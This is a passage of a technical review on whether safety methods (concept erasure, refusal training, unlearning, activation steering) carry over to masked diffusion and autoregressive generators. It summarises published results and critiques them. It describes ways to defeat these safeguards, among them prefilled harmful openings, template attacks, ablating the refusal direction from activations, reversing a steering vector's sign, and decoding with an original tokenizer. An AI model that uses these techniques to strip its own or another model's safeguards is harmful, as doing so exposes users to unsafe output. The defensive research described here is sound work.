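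Flat distributions would also change the order of generation, because the sampler commits the most confident tokens first. Positions where erasure had flattened the distribution would be filled last, when the surrounding tokens would largely determine what fits there. If those tokens already suggest a nude body, the model may still draw one, so a test of erasure on a masked generator should cover several sampling schedules.

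Negative prompting for autoregressive models should work on masked generators without changes. ScaleErasure's method of choosing tokens could also carry over if the generator reads the prompt through cross-attention, but its method of choosing bits requires a tokenizer like Infinity's. EAR would have to use blocks of the image instead of windows of consecutive tokens. SACE has no clear counterpart, because a masked generator first fixes the tokens it is most certain of, perhaps a patch of plain background, and there is no reason to expect the whole concept to depend on them.

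### Editing the codebook

Autoregressive and masked image generators both use a tokenizer codebook, which diffusion models lack. A developer could try to build a safe codebook by changing what the decoder draws for the entries needed to depict an unsafe concept. The generator would choose its tokens as before, so no prefix would change and no errors would accumulate. The edit would not depend on the order of generation, so an autoregressive and a masked generator with the same tokenizer could both use it.

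Erasing a concept by editing the tokenizer's codebook is hard because a single entry means very little. In Tian and colleagues' tokenizer, a token on the finest grid covers an area of about 16 by 16 pixels. The entries that make up a nude body also make up faces and hands, so changing them would damage most pictures of people. Infinity has no list of entries to edit, because its tokens are strings of independent bits. A safe codebook is also easy to bypass when the original tokenizer is public, since a user can decode the same tokens with the original.

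## Do refusal training and unlearning carry over to masked diffusion language models?

Refusal training and unlearning are the text counterparts of concept erasure. Researchers developed both on autoregressive models, but both need little more than a loss on reply tokens, so they can also be applied to masked models such as LLaDA and Dream. However, a masked model can receive any mixture of masked and unmasked tokens as input, and refusal training covers only a few of those mixtures.

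### Shallow alignment

Refusal training mainly changes an autoregressive model's predictions for the first few tokens of its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base versions on the same harmful replies, and found that their predictions differed strongly at the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

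Safety training only has to make the model begin with a refusal, because a refusal is easy to continue. When Qi and colleagues fixed a short refusal phrase at the start of the reply, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base version of Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma.

The usual training data give the model no reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example replies do not write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, harmful openings rarely occur and so are rarely penalized. Attacks that control the opening of a reply exploit this. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% when enough harmful tokens were already in place.

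Qi and colleagues address this by training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The problem persists. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, with a version that introduces the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.

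Unlike an autoregressive model, a masked diffusion model can generate later tokens of its reply before the first one, so "the first few tokens" could mean the tokens at the start of the text or the ones generated first.

### Early steps and early positions

The instruction-tuned masked models refuse plain harmful requests about as reliably as autoregressive ones. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The base version of LLaDA gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of them, and the instruction-tuned version to 1.3%. For Dream, the figures were 66.5% and 1.9%.

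To find where refusals arise, Wang and colleagues recorded the denoising steps (the rounds in which the model predicts and commits tokens) and the token positions at which "sorry" and "can't" were most often the model's top prediction. Both words clustered in the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions.

They then tested whether a phrase's position in the reply matters, separately from when it appears during generation. Before generation began, they fixed either a refusal phrase or an agreeing phrase at one of five positions in an otherwise masked 128-token reply. The model therefore had the phrase from the first step, wherever it was in the reply. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies.

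| Model | Fixed phrase | None | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base | refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA, tuned | agreeing | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, tuned | agreeing | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A phrase generated early matters wherever it appears in the text, but it matters most near the beginning. Wang and colleagues call the effect of early generation *shallow-step alignment*. It has no autoregressive equivalent, because an autoregressive model cannot condition on a phrase that comes later in its reply.

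The effect of position may be smaller than the table suggests. A phrase placed three quarters of the way through the reply leaves only about 30 tokens after it, which is little room for harmful instructions. Rates for the late positions might be higher in longer replies.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues committed a single refusal word at a chosen step, but only if that word was the model's top prediction somewhere in the reply. On the base models, this helped in the first few steps and did little after about step 8. Some of the decline may come from the condition itself, since a reply that is already turning harmful has fewer places where a refusal word is the top prediction.

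### Refusals that the model predicts but does not commit

A masked model commits only some of its predictions at each step, so a refusal can appear among them and then vanish. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built a list of refusal words from tokens that the tuned model favoured more than the base model did on harmful prompts, then dropped those that were also common on harmless prompts. They counted a reply as showing a refusal signal if any listed word became the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions.

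| Replies | Showed a refusal signal | Committed a refusal word | Average persistence of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

The gap in commitment follows almost by definition, because nearly all the safe replies are refusals. The 98% is surprising but probably too high, because LLaDA's list includes "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily appear in a compliant answer. The harmless prompts used to clean the list were programming problems, where such words are rare. Counting the same signal on everyday harmless questions would show how much of it reflects a tendency to refuse.

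Other evidence does suggest that the model represents harm before it fills in any of the reply. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on LLaDA's internal activations at the reply positions while all of those positions were still masked. They tested it on template attacks, which specifically target masked models and succeeded 97.1% of the time against LLaDA without a defence. The classifier reduced the success rate to 6.3%, compared with 63.4% for one that used only activations from the prompt.

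Their detector, ReFuse, takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores and blocks the request if the result exceeds a threshold. Across nine kinds of harmful prompts, it lowered the average attack success rate on LLaDA from 63.3% to 3.3% and refused fewer than 1% of ordinary benchmark questions. It was weaker on Dream, where one family of rewritten prompts still succeeded 87.2% of the time.

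Autoregressive models also detect more harm internally than their output reflects. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this internal signal grows as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is clear mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much less clear at the tokens of the reply.

### Refusal-aware early commitment

Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a decoding rule, refusal-aware early commitment (RAEC), which needs no training. It watches the first eight positions during the first eight steps. At each position that is still hidden, it adds up the probability of all the refusal words and, separately, of ten words that suggest compliance. The position qualifies if it meets three conditions:

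- the refusal words together exceed a small threshold, 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream
- they exceed the compliance words by at least 0.1 percentage points
- at least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens

If a position qualifies for three steps in a row, the sampler commits the most likely refusal word there. It does this at most twice per reply and otherwise generates as usual.

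| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, unsafe | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT with template attack | 8.6% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| HarmBench, unsafe | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| HarmBench with template attack | 40.5% | 34.0% | 26.5% | 12.8% |
| School mathematics, correct | 54.7% | 54.4% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
| News classification, correct | 82.3% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.3% |

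RAEC roughly halved Dream's rates on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, but helped LLaDA much less. The only result that got worse was LLaDA's on plain StrongREJECT requests, where it gave one more unsafe reply out of 313. LLaDA's rate fell from 48% to 36% against PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts automatically.

RAEC's effect also depends on its settings. On JailbreakBench, a third set of requests, the template attack succeeded 8% of the time without RAEC and 6% with the default settings. Other settings gave rates between 5% and 9%, so some were no better than leaving RAEC off. Two human judges saw a larger improvement with the default settings, with the success rate falling from 14% to 7% according to one judge and from 12% to 8% according to the other.

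RAEC can help only when the model is already close to refusing. If an attack keeps refusal words out of the early predictions, RAEC has no effect.

### A2D: training the model to stop anywhere

A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, changes the training so that a masked model can refuse from any unfinished reply. Each training step works as follows:

1. The developer takes a prompt and a complete reply, either from a harmful set or from a set of safe replies.
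2. The developer hides tokens of the reply at a random masking rate λ, as in ordinary masked training.
3. If the reply is harmful, the correct answer at every hidden position is the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a reply stops. If it is safe, the correct answer is the original token.
4. The usual cross-entropy loss moves the model towards those answers.

Suppose a harmful reply has 100 tokens. With λ = 0.9, about ten are visible, as they would be early in generation. With λ = 0.1, about 90 are visible, and the model has to stop even though the harmful text is nearly complete. Random masking covers every stage in between and hides tokens at arbitrary positions, so what the model learns does not depend on the order of generation.

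Ordinary refusal training on a masked model also hides random tokens, but it hides them in a refusal. The model learns to complete the refusal from the tokens still visible, so it is never trained to refuse when the response already contains harmful text. Qi and colleagues found the same gap in the training data for autoregressive models.

Jeung and colleagues compared A2D with three alternatives, all trained on top of the instruction-tuned models. Refusal training used harmful prompts paired with refusals, while supervised fine-tuning used only safe examples with helpful replies. VRPO, a preference method, trained the model to favour safe replies over harmful ones. In the table, "fixed prompts" are harmful prompts that the attacker does not adapt to the model, and the last column averages five kinds of attack.

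| Model and training | General | Mathematics | Coding | Fixed prompts | Template attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, original | 66.6 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 14.6% | 82.9% | 60.2% |
| + refusal training | 66.2 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 5.0% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 65.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 44.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| + preference training | 66.5 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 2.5% | 45.0% | 21.6% |
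| + A2D | 66.2 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| Dream, original | 63.0 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 0.2% | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| + refusal training | 62.0 | 46.9 | 54.3 | 0.0% | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 61.7 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 31.5% | 89.4% | 59.2% |
| + preference training | 62.9 | 56.2 | 56.4 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 22.7% |
| + A2D | 62.2 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Refusal training helped against fixed prompts but did almost nothing against template attacks. Supervised fine-tuning on safe examples made both models much less safe against fixed prompts, which also happens to autoregressive models after harmless fine-tuning. Preference training was the best of the older methods, perhaps because its data include examples of harmful replies to avoid. A2D outperformed it and reduced capability only slightly.

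Before any defence, template attacks on LLaDA succeeded more than 80% of the time on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench in Jeung and colleagues' tests, but only about 8% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues' human judges found a success rate of only 12–14% on JailbreakBench, so the choice of an automatic judge does not explain the gap. Reply length may explain it, since Jeung and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and found that shorter replies made the instruction-tuned model look safer. RAEC's results therefore cannot be ranked against A2D's.

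The end-of-sequence token seems to contribute little to safety. When Jeung and colleagues used a rare word, a common word or an unused symbol as the target instead, template attacks still succeeded only 1.9–3.1% of the time. However, the model scored only 55.3 to 60.5 on a standard test of general knowledge with these substitutes, compared with 63.2 with the end-of-sequence token, which it already produces routinely as padding. The protection must come mostly from training on partly visible harmful text. If so, Qi and colleagues' remedy, which trains on replies that turn from harm to refusal, might also work well under random masking, but the comparison does not include it.

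A2D remained effective when Jeung and colleagues changed the order of generation. They tested left to right, right to left, random order and two confidence-based orders, and template attacks succeeded at most 3.8% of the time. The success rate of automatically rewritten prompts depended more on the order. On LLaDA with A2D, it was 8.8% from right to left and 22.5% from left to right.

A2D had mixed results on over-refusal. With A2D, none of the three models tested refused any prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the 70 longest prompts of a similar benchmark, LLaDA complied with 47.1% after A2D, compared with 55.7% before it and 25.7% after refusal training.

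The probability of the end-of-sequence token can also be used to detect harmful prompts. Stopping generation whenever this probability exceeds 0.9 at the first masked position in the first step rejects harmful prompts six times as fast and wrongly rejects 1.6% of harmless ones. A threshold of 0.8 makes rejection 19.3 times as fast but wrongly rejects more harmless prompts.

A2D's central idea also transfers in the opposite direction, from masked to autoregressive models, even though the method was designed for generation in any order. Jeung and colleagues trained two autoregressive models to emit the end-of-sequence token after a harmful beginning. Average attack success fell from 27.4% to 4.1% on Qwen 2.5 and from 33.8% to 15.0% on Llama 3.1. The success rate of attacks that control the opening of the reply fell to zero on both.

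### Which part of the reply needs aligning?

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that safety training should target the middle of a reply instead of its beginning. In tests on LLaDA, a harmful phrase fixed in the middle of a reply did more damage than one at the start. The model often returned to a refusal after a harmful start, but a harmful phrase in the middle could draw it away from a refusal it had already begun.

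They also argue that attackers can hardly force text into the middle of a reply, because in practice LLaDA generates roughly from left to right, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. An automated attack that tried to force a chosen phrase succeeded 33% of the time at the start of the reply and 2% of the time at the thirtieth token.

MOSA uses reinforcement learning on tokens 20 to 60. The reward is higher when a refusal sentence is likely somewhere in that window and a harmful sentence is unlikely. Each refusal sentence ends with an end-of-sequence token, so even a reply that starts with harmful text stays short. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

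As a control, Xie and colleagues ran the same training with the window at the start of the reply. Averaged over eight attacks on the AdvBench prompts, the success rate was 73% for the original LLaDA, 30% after training on the start and 7% after training on the middle. Mathematics scores fell from 69.8 to 68.3 and coding scores from 32.8 to 30.4. Because the two trained versions differ only in the window, the results are good evidence that the middle is worth training on. Xie and colleagues did not test template attacks. These attacks can control text in the middle of a reply, so the claim that the middle is out of an attacker's reach does not hold for them.

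These three accounts agree more than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues describe where current models refuse, while the other two papers propose where developers should train them to refuse. Jeung and colleagues also compared tuned and base versions of LLaDA throughout generation. The difference between them was large in the earliest steps and faded quickly in every generation order they tried, which matches shallow-step alignment. After A2D, the difference stayed large.

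In Xie and colleagues' measurements, LLaDA filled 128 tokens in 32 steps, or four per step. Because it fills them in nearly left-to-right order, it reaches tokens 20 to 60 at about steps 5 to 15, just after the first 8% of steps, in which refusals usually appear. MOSA gives the model a second chance to refuse at that point, while A2D gives it a chance at every hidden position.

Wang and colleagues found that an agreeing phrase does less damage when it appears later in the reply, while Xie and colleagues found the opposite. Neither experiment isolates the effect of position. Xie and colleagues used one kind of phrase at the start and another in the middle, so the wording changed too. Wang and colleagues kept the wording the same but left fewer tokens after the later phrases. Settling the question would require using the same phrases at every position and leaving the same number of tokens after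 each.

The choice may not matter much to a developer, since A2D covers both the beginning and the middle of a response. MOSA has the advantage of training in about twelve minutes on two graphics processors. No published test compares the two methods on the same attacks. Researchers can also try to change refusal during generation by steering the model's activations.

### Unlearning under random masking

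Unlearning tries to remove the dangerous or private knowledge that refusal training leaves in the model. Most unlearning methods for autoregressive models use the probability of the reply y that the model should forget, given its prompt x, which they compute by multiplying the token probabilities in order. A masked model has no fixed token order, so it can't compute the probability this way. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the negative logarithm of that probability with L, the masked fine-tuning loss averaged over random maskings of the reply.

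This one substitution converts a whole family of methods. Gradient ascent, the simplest, trains the model to make L as large as possible on the material to forget. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares L with its value in a frozen copy of the model:

NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ(β · (L − L_frozen))

Here σ is the logistic function, and β sets how quickly the pressure weakens once L exceeds the frozen copy's value. VRPO, the preference method compared with A2D, makes a similar substitution. A single random masking gives only a noisy estimate of L, so VRPO averages over several. Jeung and colleagues found that VRPO used about three times as much computation per training step as A2D.

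Gradient ascent and NPO push the model away from its old answers without giving it anything to move towards. Lee and colleagues tracked both during training and found that they kept drifting from the original model. Their own method, Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), adds a destination. A frozen copy of the model sees the same partly hidden reply, ỹ, with the prompt hidden as well. The model in training, which sees the prompt, learns to match this prediction at every hidden position:

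MDU loss = average of KL( p(· | x, ỹ) ‖ q_τ ), with q_τ proportional to p_frozen(· | prompt hidden, ỹ)^τ

At τ = 0, the target gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. At τ = 1, the model should answer as if it had not seen the question. This is the same as ESD with η = 0 in image generators, where the model learns to respond to an unwanted concept as it would to an empty prompt.

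Lee and colleagues tested MDU on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They first taught both models facts about all the authors and then tried to remove the facts about 20 of them. The table shows how closely the answers overlap with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. A good method produces low overlap for those 20 authors and high overlap for the rest.

| Method | LLaDA, forget | LLaDA, keep | Dream, forget | Dream, keep |
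|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

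The converted unlearning methods run, but they either cause too little forgetting or damage what the model should keep. MDU is clearly better at τ = 0 and τ = 0.5. For LLaDA on TOFU, τ = 1 led to the most forgetting and the least preservation, although Lee and colleagues describe low values of τ as giving stronger forgetting and high values as giving better preservation.

Adjusting τ also worked as described on a second benchmark, RWKU, which was used to test unlearning of ten public figures, one at a time, in LLaDA. Raising τ from 0 to 1 increased the score on the target facts from 0.02 to 0.11 and the score on knowledge of related people from 0.33 to 0.43. These scores were 0.49 and 0.55 before unlearning, and 0.09 and 0.25 after unlearning with NPO.

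A model can score low on remembering and still give poor answers. At τ = 0, LLaDA often produced broken text when asked about an author it had been trained to forget. At τ = 1, it was fluent but tended to make facts up. When asked who starred in *Enter the Dragon*, it named Bruce Willis instead of Bruce Lee. When asked for an invented author's date of birth, it gave the wrong day and month but the right year, so it may have retained part of the fact. A confident false answer about a real person could be worse than a refusal.

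MDU's target also weakens as more of the reply becomes visible. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the model was meant to forget that an author is continuing a particular series of novels. Once the name of the series was visible in the partly finished reply, the frozen copy gave much the same answer without being given the question, so training on such a reply removes little. As with erasure on masked image generators, training more often on mostly hidden replies might help.

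It is unclear whether unlearning is harder in a masked model than in an autoregressive one, because Lee and colleagues ran every method on masked models only, and gradient ascent is known to severely damage autoregressive models too. They also tried five values of τ for MDU but list a single setting for each older method, which favours MDU. They did not test whether an attacker could recover the forgotten facts, for example by fine-tuning the model briefly or by having it generate in an unusual order. Testing unusual orders matters particularly for masked models, because MDU trains on randomly hidden replies, whereas the partly finished replies in actual use are only those that a particular sampler produces.

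## Does steering carry over?

Steering intervenes while a model generates and, unlike refusal training and unlearning, does not change its weights. Researchers steer models in three ways, and each requires something different from the generator.

Guidance runs the network on extra prompts at each sampling step and combines the predictions, so the network must be able to make predictions for several prompts from the same unfinished output. Activation steering adds a vector to the network's activations or removes one from them. It requires access to the layers and a direction in their activations that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. Steering by outside gradients uses a separate model's gradients to adjust the unfinished picture and lower the unsafe score that model gives it. This requires a recognizable picture partway through generation and a state that can change by small amounts.

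### Guidance at each sampling step

The best-known early method is Safe Latent Diffusion. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction to classifier-free guidance, for a prompt S that lists unsafe subjects such as violence, nudity and drug use:

guided noise = ε̂(∅) + s · [ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅) − μ · (ε̂(S) − ε̂(∅))]

The factor μ has a separate value for every number in the latent. It is zero unless ε̂(c) − ε̂(S) falls below a threshold, and then it grows with the size of that difference, up to 1. To preserve the picture's layout, the method usually makes no corrections during the first 5 to 20 of about 50 steps.

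On Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 13% with strong settings and to 9% with the strongest, based on ten images for each of 4,703 risky prompts. Using the list of unsafe concepts as an ordinary negative prompt reduced the share to 18%. The classifiers wrongly flag roughly 9% of images, so most of those still flagged at the strongest settings may be false positives.

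Guidance can only subtract a concept that the model has learned. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all unsafe material from the training data, which conflicts with data filtering. The conflict may be small in practice. Guidance reduced nudity further on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images, than on version 1.4.

The formula works on logits as well as on noise. *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025) already applies classifier-free guidance to the logits for each of an image's 576 tokens, so a developer could add a third prediction to that calculation. The waiting period is harder to transfer, because anything unsafe that a next-token model generates in the first rows would stay in the image.

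A next-scale model is closer to diffusion in this respect. ScaleErasure, the method of Wang and colleagues, waits until the third scale to intervene and stops making its extra predictions once it reaches the large token maps. Without that early stop, it would add 35% to the time per image instead of 9%. Steering can't stop early in a row-by-row generator, because the last rows can be as unsafe as the first.

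Guidance can also fail within one family. FLUX.1-schnell is a distilled model, trained to imitate a slower generator in far fewer steps. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) points out that such models run at a fixed guidance scale, which causes trouble for erasure methods that rely on negative guidance. Safe Latent Diffusion would have the same trouble. Its shortest recommended waiting period would also be longer than the whole generation, since FLUX.1-schnell normally finishes in four steps.

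### A refusal direction in masked language models

Activation steering doesn't depend on guidance. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in an autoregressive language model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a direction in LLaDA and two other masked diffusion models.

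They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through the model once each, without generating replies. At each layer, and at several of the fixed template tokens around the prompt, they computed

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts), scaled to length 1

They used 32 more harmful prompts to pick the most effective v. During generation, they removed that one direction from every activation h, at every layer, position and step:

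h′ = h − (h · v) v

This experiment is an attack, since removing the direction stops the model from refusing. On 100 harmful requests, LLaDA's refusal rate fell from 97% to 0%, and the share of its replies that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 99% to 16%. Shnaidman and colleagues did not test adding the direction to make a model refuse more often, which is what a developer would want.

The direction worked when applied to all tokens at every denoising step, but steering the prompt tokens had much more effect than steering the reply, and most of the effect came from the first step. Steering only in the last few steps had little effect. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that masked models settle on a refusal early.

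Masked models also have more token positions from which the direction can be extracted. In an autoregressive model, the template tokens before the prompt can't attend to it, so their activations are the same for every request and subtracting the two means gives zero. In LLaDA, every token attends to every other, and a direction taken from before the prompt was nearly as effective as one taken from after it (19% of replies passed, compared with 16%).

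Shnaidman and colleagues took the direction they had found in LLaDA and removed it from Llama 3, an autoregressive model of similar size. Refusals and safety scores did not change measurably. They conclude that the models' representations of safety depend on the architecture.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the vector was copied without being translated into the new model's coordinates. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the five-hundredth number in LLaDA's activations doesn't correspond to the five-hundredth in Llama's. A copied vector is therefore close to a random direction in the new model. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, and a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it should do almost nothing. The same null result would be likely even if both models represented refusal in the same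 way. Copying a vector between two unrelated autoregressive models would have been a useful control, and it would probably have failed too.

The procedure for finding a direction did carry over, with little change apart from the extra template positions. Whether a *translated* direction would work on Llama remains open.

### Translating a direction between models

Tobia Poppi and colleagues did translate the vector. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, they found a safety direction in a language model and used it to steer image generators. They started from 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ in one unsafe detail, such as a man lying still on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. They averaged each prompt's final-layer activations over its tokens to get h, and then averaged the differences:

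v_source = average of [h(safe prompt) − h(unsafe prompt)]

To connect the two models, they ran 27,000 harmless texts, mostly captions and encyclopedia passages, through both. Let A and B hold the activations from the source and the target, one column per text, after subtracting each model's mean. They tried three kinds of mapping T from the source to the target:

- A rotation. A singular value decomposition factors BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ, and the mapping is UVᵀ. It turns the source space to match the target as closely as possible without stretching it.
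- A linear map W, chosen to minimize ‖WA − B‖² + λ‖W‖². It can stretch some directions and shrink others, and λ discourages large weights.
- A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained to predict B from A.

A mapping fitted to harmless text may give the safety direction the wrong length, so they reset it:

v_target = β · ‖v_source‖ · T(v_source) / ‖T(v_source)‖

Here β is the typical length of the target's activations on harmless text divided by the typical length of the source's. When Poppi and colleagues skipped this step, steering was weaker and less consistent. Finally, they added α · v_target to each token's vector in the target generator's text encoder.

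The table shows results with Llama 3.1 as the source and the same 4,703 risky prompts. Each cell gives the share of unsafe images, then FID on harmless captions. "Category names" is a vector built in the target's own encoder from the names of the unsafe categories, and "native" is a direction learned in the target from the unsafe prompts.

| Vector added | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
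|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 29.2 | 28.6% / 34.5 | 38.4% / 31.5 | 30.4% / 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1% / 31.8 | 29.9% / 36.6 | 22.2% / 42.1 | 17.1% / 45.8 |
| Category names | 14.9% / 38.5 | 17.9% / 33.0 | 40.7% / 31.4 | 28.3% / 31.5 |
| Native | 8.5% / 35.3 | 9.6% / 43.5 | 16.3% / 34.6 | 9.1% / 42.1 |
| Llama, rotation | 3.8% / 34.4 | 3.5% / 49.1 | 8.7% / 43.1 | 0.2% / 73.5 |
| Llama, linear map | 11.0% / 35.5 | 12.4% / 42.4 | 17.1% / 33.9 | 10.5% / 42.2 |
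| Llama, neural network | 11.4% / 34.4 | 12.4% / 41.8 | 18.4% / 33.6 | 12.1% / 42.7 |

The linear map gives the best evidence that the models share a safety direction. Its results are close to the native vector's in both columns for all four generators, as we would expect if the translated vector points in roughly the same direction as the native one. The neural network did no better, so a linear relationship seems to capture most of what transfers.

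The rotation gives the most striking reductions, but they are harder to interpret. Poppi and colleagues call the native vector an upper bound, yet the rotated vector beats it everywhere. On FLUX.1-schnell this looks like a real improvement, since FID is slightly better too. On Z-Image the unsafe share drops to almost nothing, but FID more than doubles and the images match their captions much less closely. Some of that drop may reflect degraded images, because a safety classifier will also pass images that show little recognizable content. A rotation can't shrink the parts of the source direction that the target's encoder hardly uses, so it may push the text vectors outside the range the generator was trained on.

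The random vector contains no information about safety and has little effect on the FLUX models, but it cuts the unsafe share from 38.4% to 22.2% on Qwen-Image and from 30.4% to 17.1% on Z-Image. That is about three quarters of the linear map's reduction on Qwen-Image and two thirds on Z-Image. These two generators seem to be easily disturbed, and some of the apparent safety comes from the disturbance.

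Subtracting the random vector's effect from the others would be wrong, because the random vector also damages the images more than the linear map does. It is fairer to compare vectors that do similar damage. On Qwen-Image, the random and rotated vectors have nearly the same FID (42.1 and 43.1), but 22.2% of images remain unsafe with the random vector and 8.7% with the rotated one. The vector's direction therefore affects safety, though less than a comparison with the unsteered model suggests.

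These results are compatible with the null result on Llama 3 because Poppi and colleagues fitted a mapping first, while Shnaidman and colleagues did not. The FLUX results also count against the idea that the type of attention is the obstacle, because Llama's tokens attend only to earlier ones, whereas tokens in FLUX's T5 encoder attend in both directions, as LLaDA's do. A natural next experiment is to fit a rotation or linear map between LLaDA and Llama 3 on harmless text and use it to transfer the refusal direction.

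The study provides much less evidence about generation methods. The vector enters the text encoder, before the image network runs. In FLUX that encoder is T5 (the vector is not applied to CLIP), and in Qwen-Image and Z-Image it is a version of the Qwen language model. All four image generators, and the video generator Wan2.2 that Poppi and colleagues also tested, appear to use flow matching. The experiment therefore shows that a safety direction can transfer between text representations, but not whether it would still work if the image network predicted tokens.

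Transferring a vector also has only a modest practical advantage, because computing a native one only requires running the same 1,000 prompt pairs through the target's text encoder, which produces no unsafe images. Anyone who controls the steering can also turn the safeguard into an attack by changing the sign of α. On Wan2.2, about 7% of outputs were unsafe at α = 5 and about 75% at α = −3.

### Steering a flow-matching and an autoregressive generator

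Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger test of transfer between families because they applied the same steering methods to Z-Image, a flow-matching model that they call a diffusion transformer, and to Infinity, an autoregressive model. They also built the set of 2,300 prompt pairs from which Poppi and colleagues drew theirs.

Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), replaces the fixed vector with a small network that decides how far to move each activation. Let h be the activation of one token and h̄ the average over all tokens at that layer:

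h′ = h + α · C(h̄) · (T(h̄) − h̄)

T is the small network, and C is a gate that equals 1 if h̄ looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

‖h̄(safe) − T(h̄(unsafe))‖ + λ · ‖h̄(safe) − T(h̄(safe))‖

The first term trains T to move unsafe activations to their safe counterparts, and the second penalizes T for changing activations that are already safe. The gate can be a box around the unsafe training examples or an ellipsoid that follows their shape more closely. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered only the later half of the layers in both the text and image components because steering early layers ruined the pictures.

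The next table shows the best reported setting for each method, tested on the 10% of pairs held out of training. Each cell gives the share of unsafe images, then the CLIP score, which measures how well images match harmless captions (higher is better).

| Method | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% / 0.35 | 31.7% / 0.33 |
| Fixed vector | 9.6% / 0.34 | 12.2% / 0.32 |
| Separate rescaling of each number (Linear-ACT) | 2.6% / 0.22 | 2.6% / 0.16 |
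| Full linear map | 8.7% / 0.25 | 3.5% / 0.10 |
| CAT | 7.0% / 0.33 | 4.8% / 0.32 |

CAT has the best balance on both generators. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as evidence that no single linear direction can control safety in image generators. Linear-ACT and the full linear map do destroy the images, especially on Infinity. But the fixed vector, the simplest method, removes 72% of the unsafe images on Z-Image and 62% on Infinity while barely lowering the CLIP score. This result matters most for transfer because an idea from autoregressive language models worked, with the same formula, on both a flow-matching and a next-scale image generator.

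The best settings for CAT did not carry over between Z-Image and Infinity. CAT worked best on Z-Image with no gate. Without a gate on Infinity, it left only 2.2% of images unsafe, but the CLIP score fell to 0.18. The box-shaped gate that suited Infinity reduced Z-Image's CLIP score to 0.23. A developer who moves CAT to a new generator can keep the training objective but has to train a new T and search for new settings.

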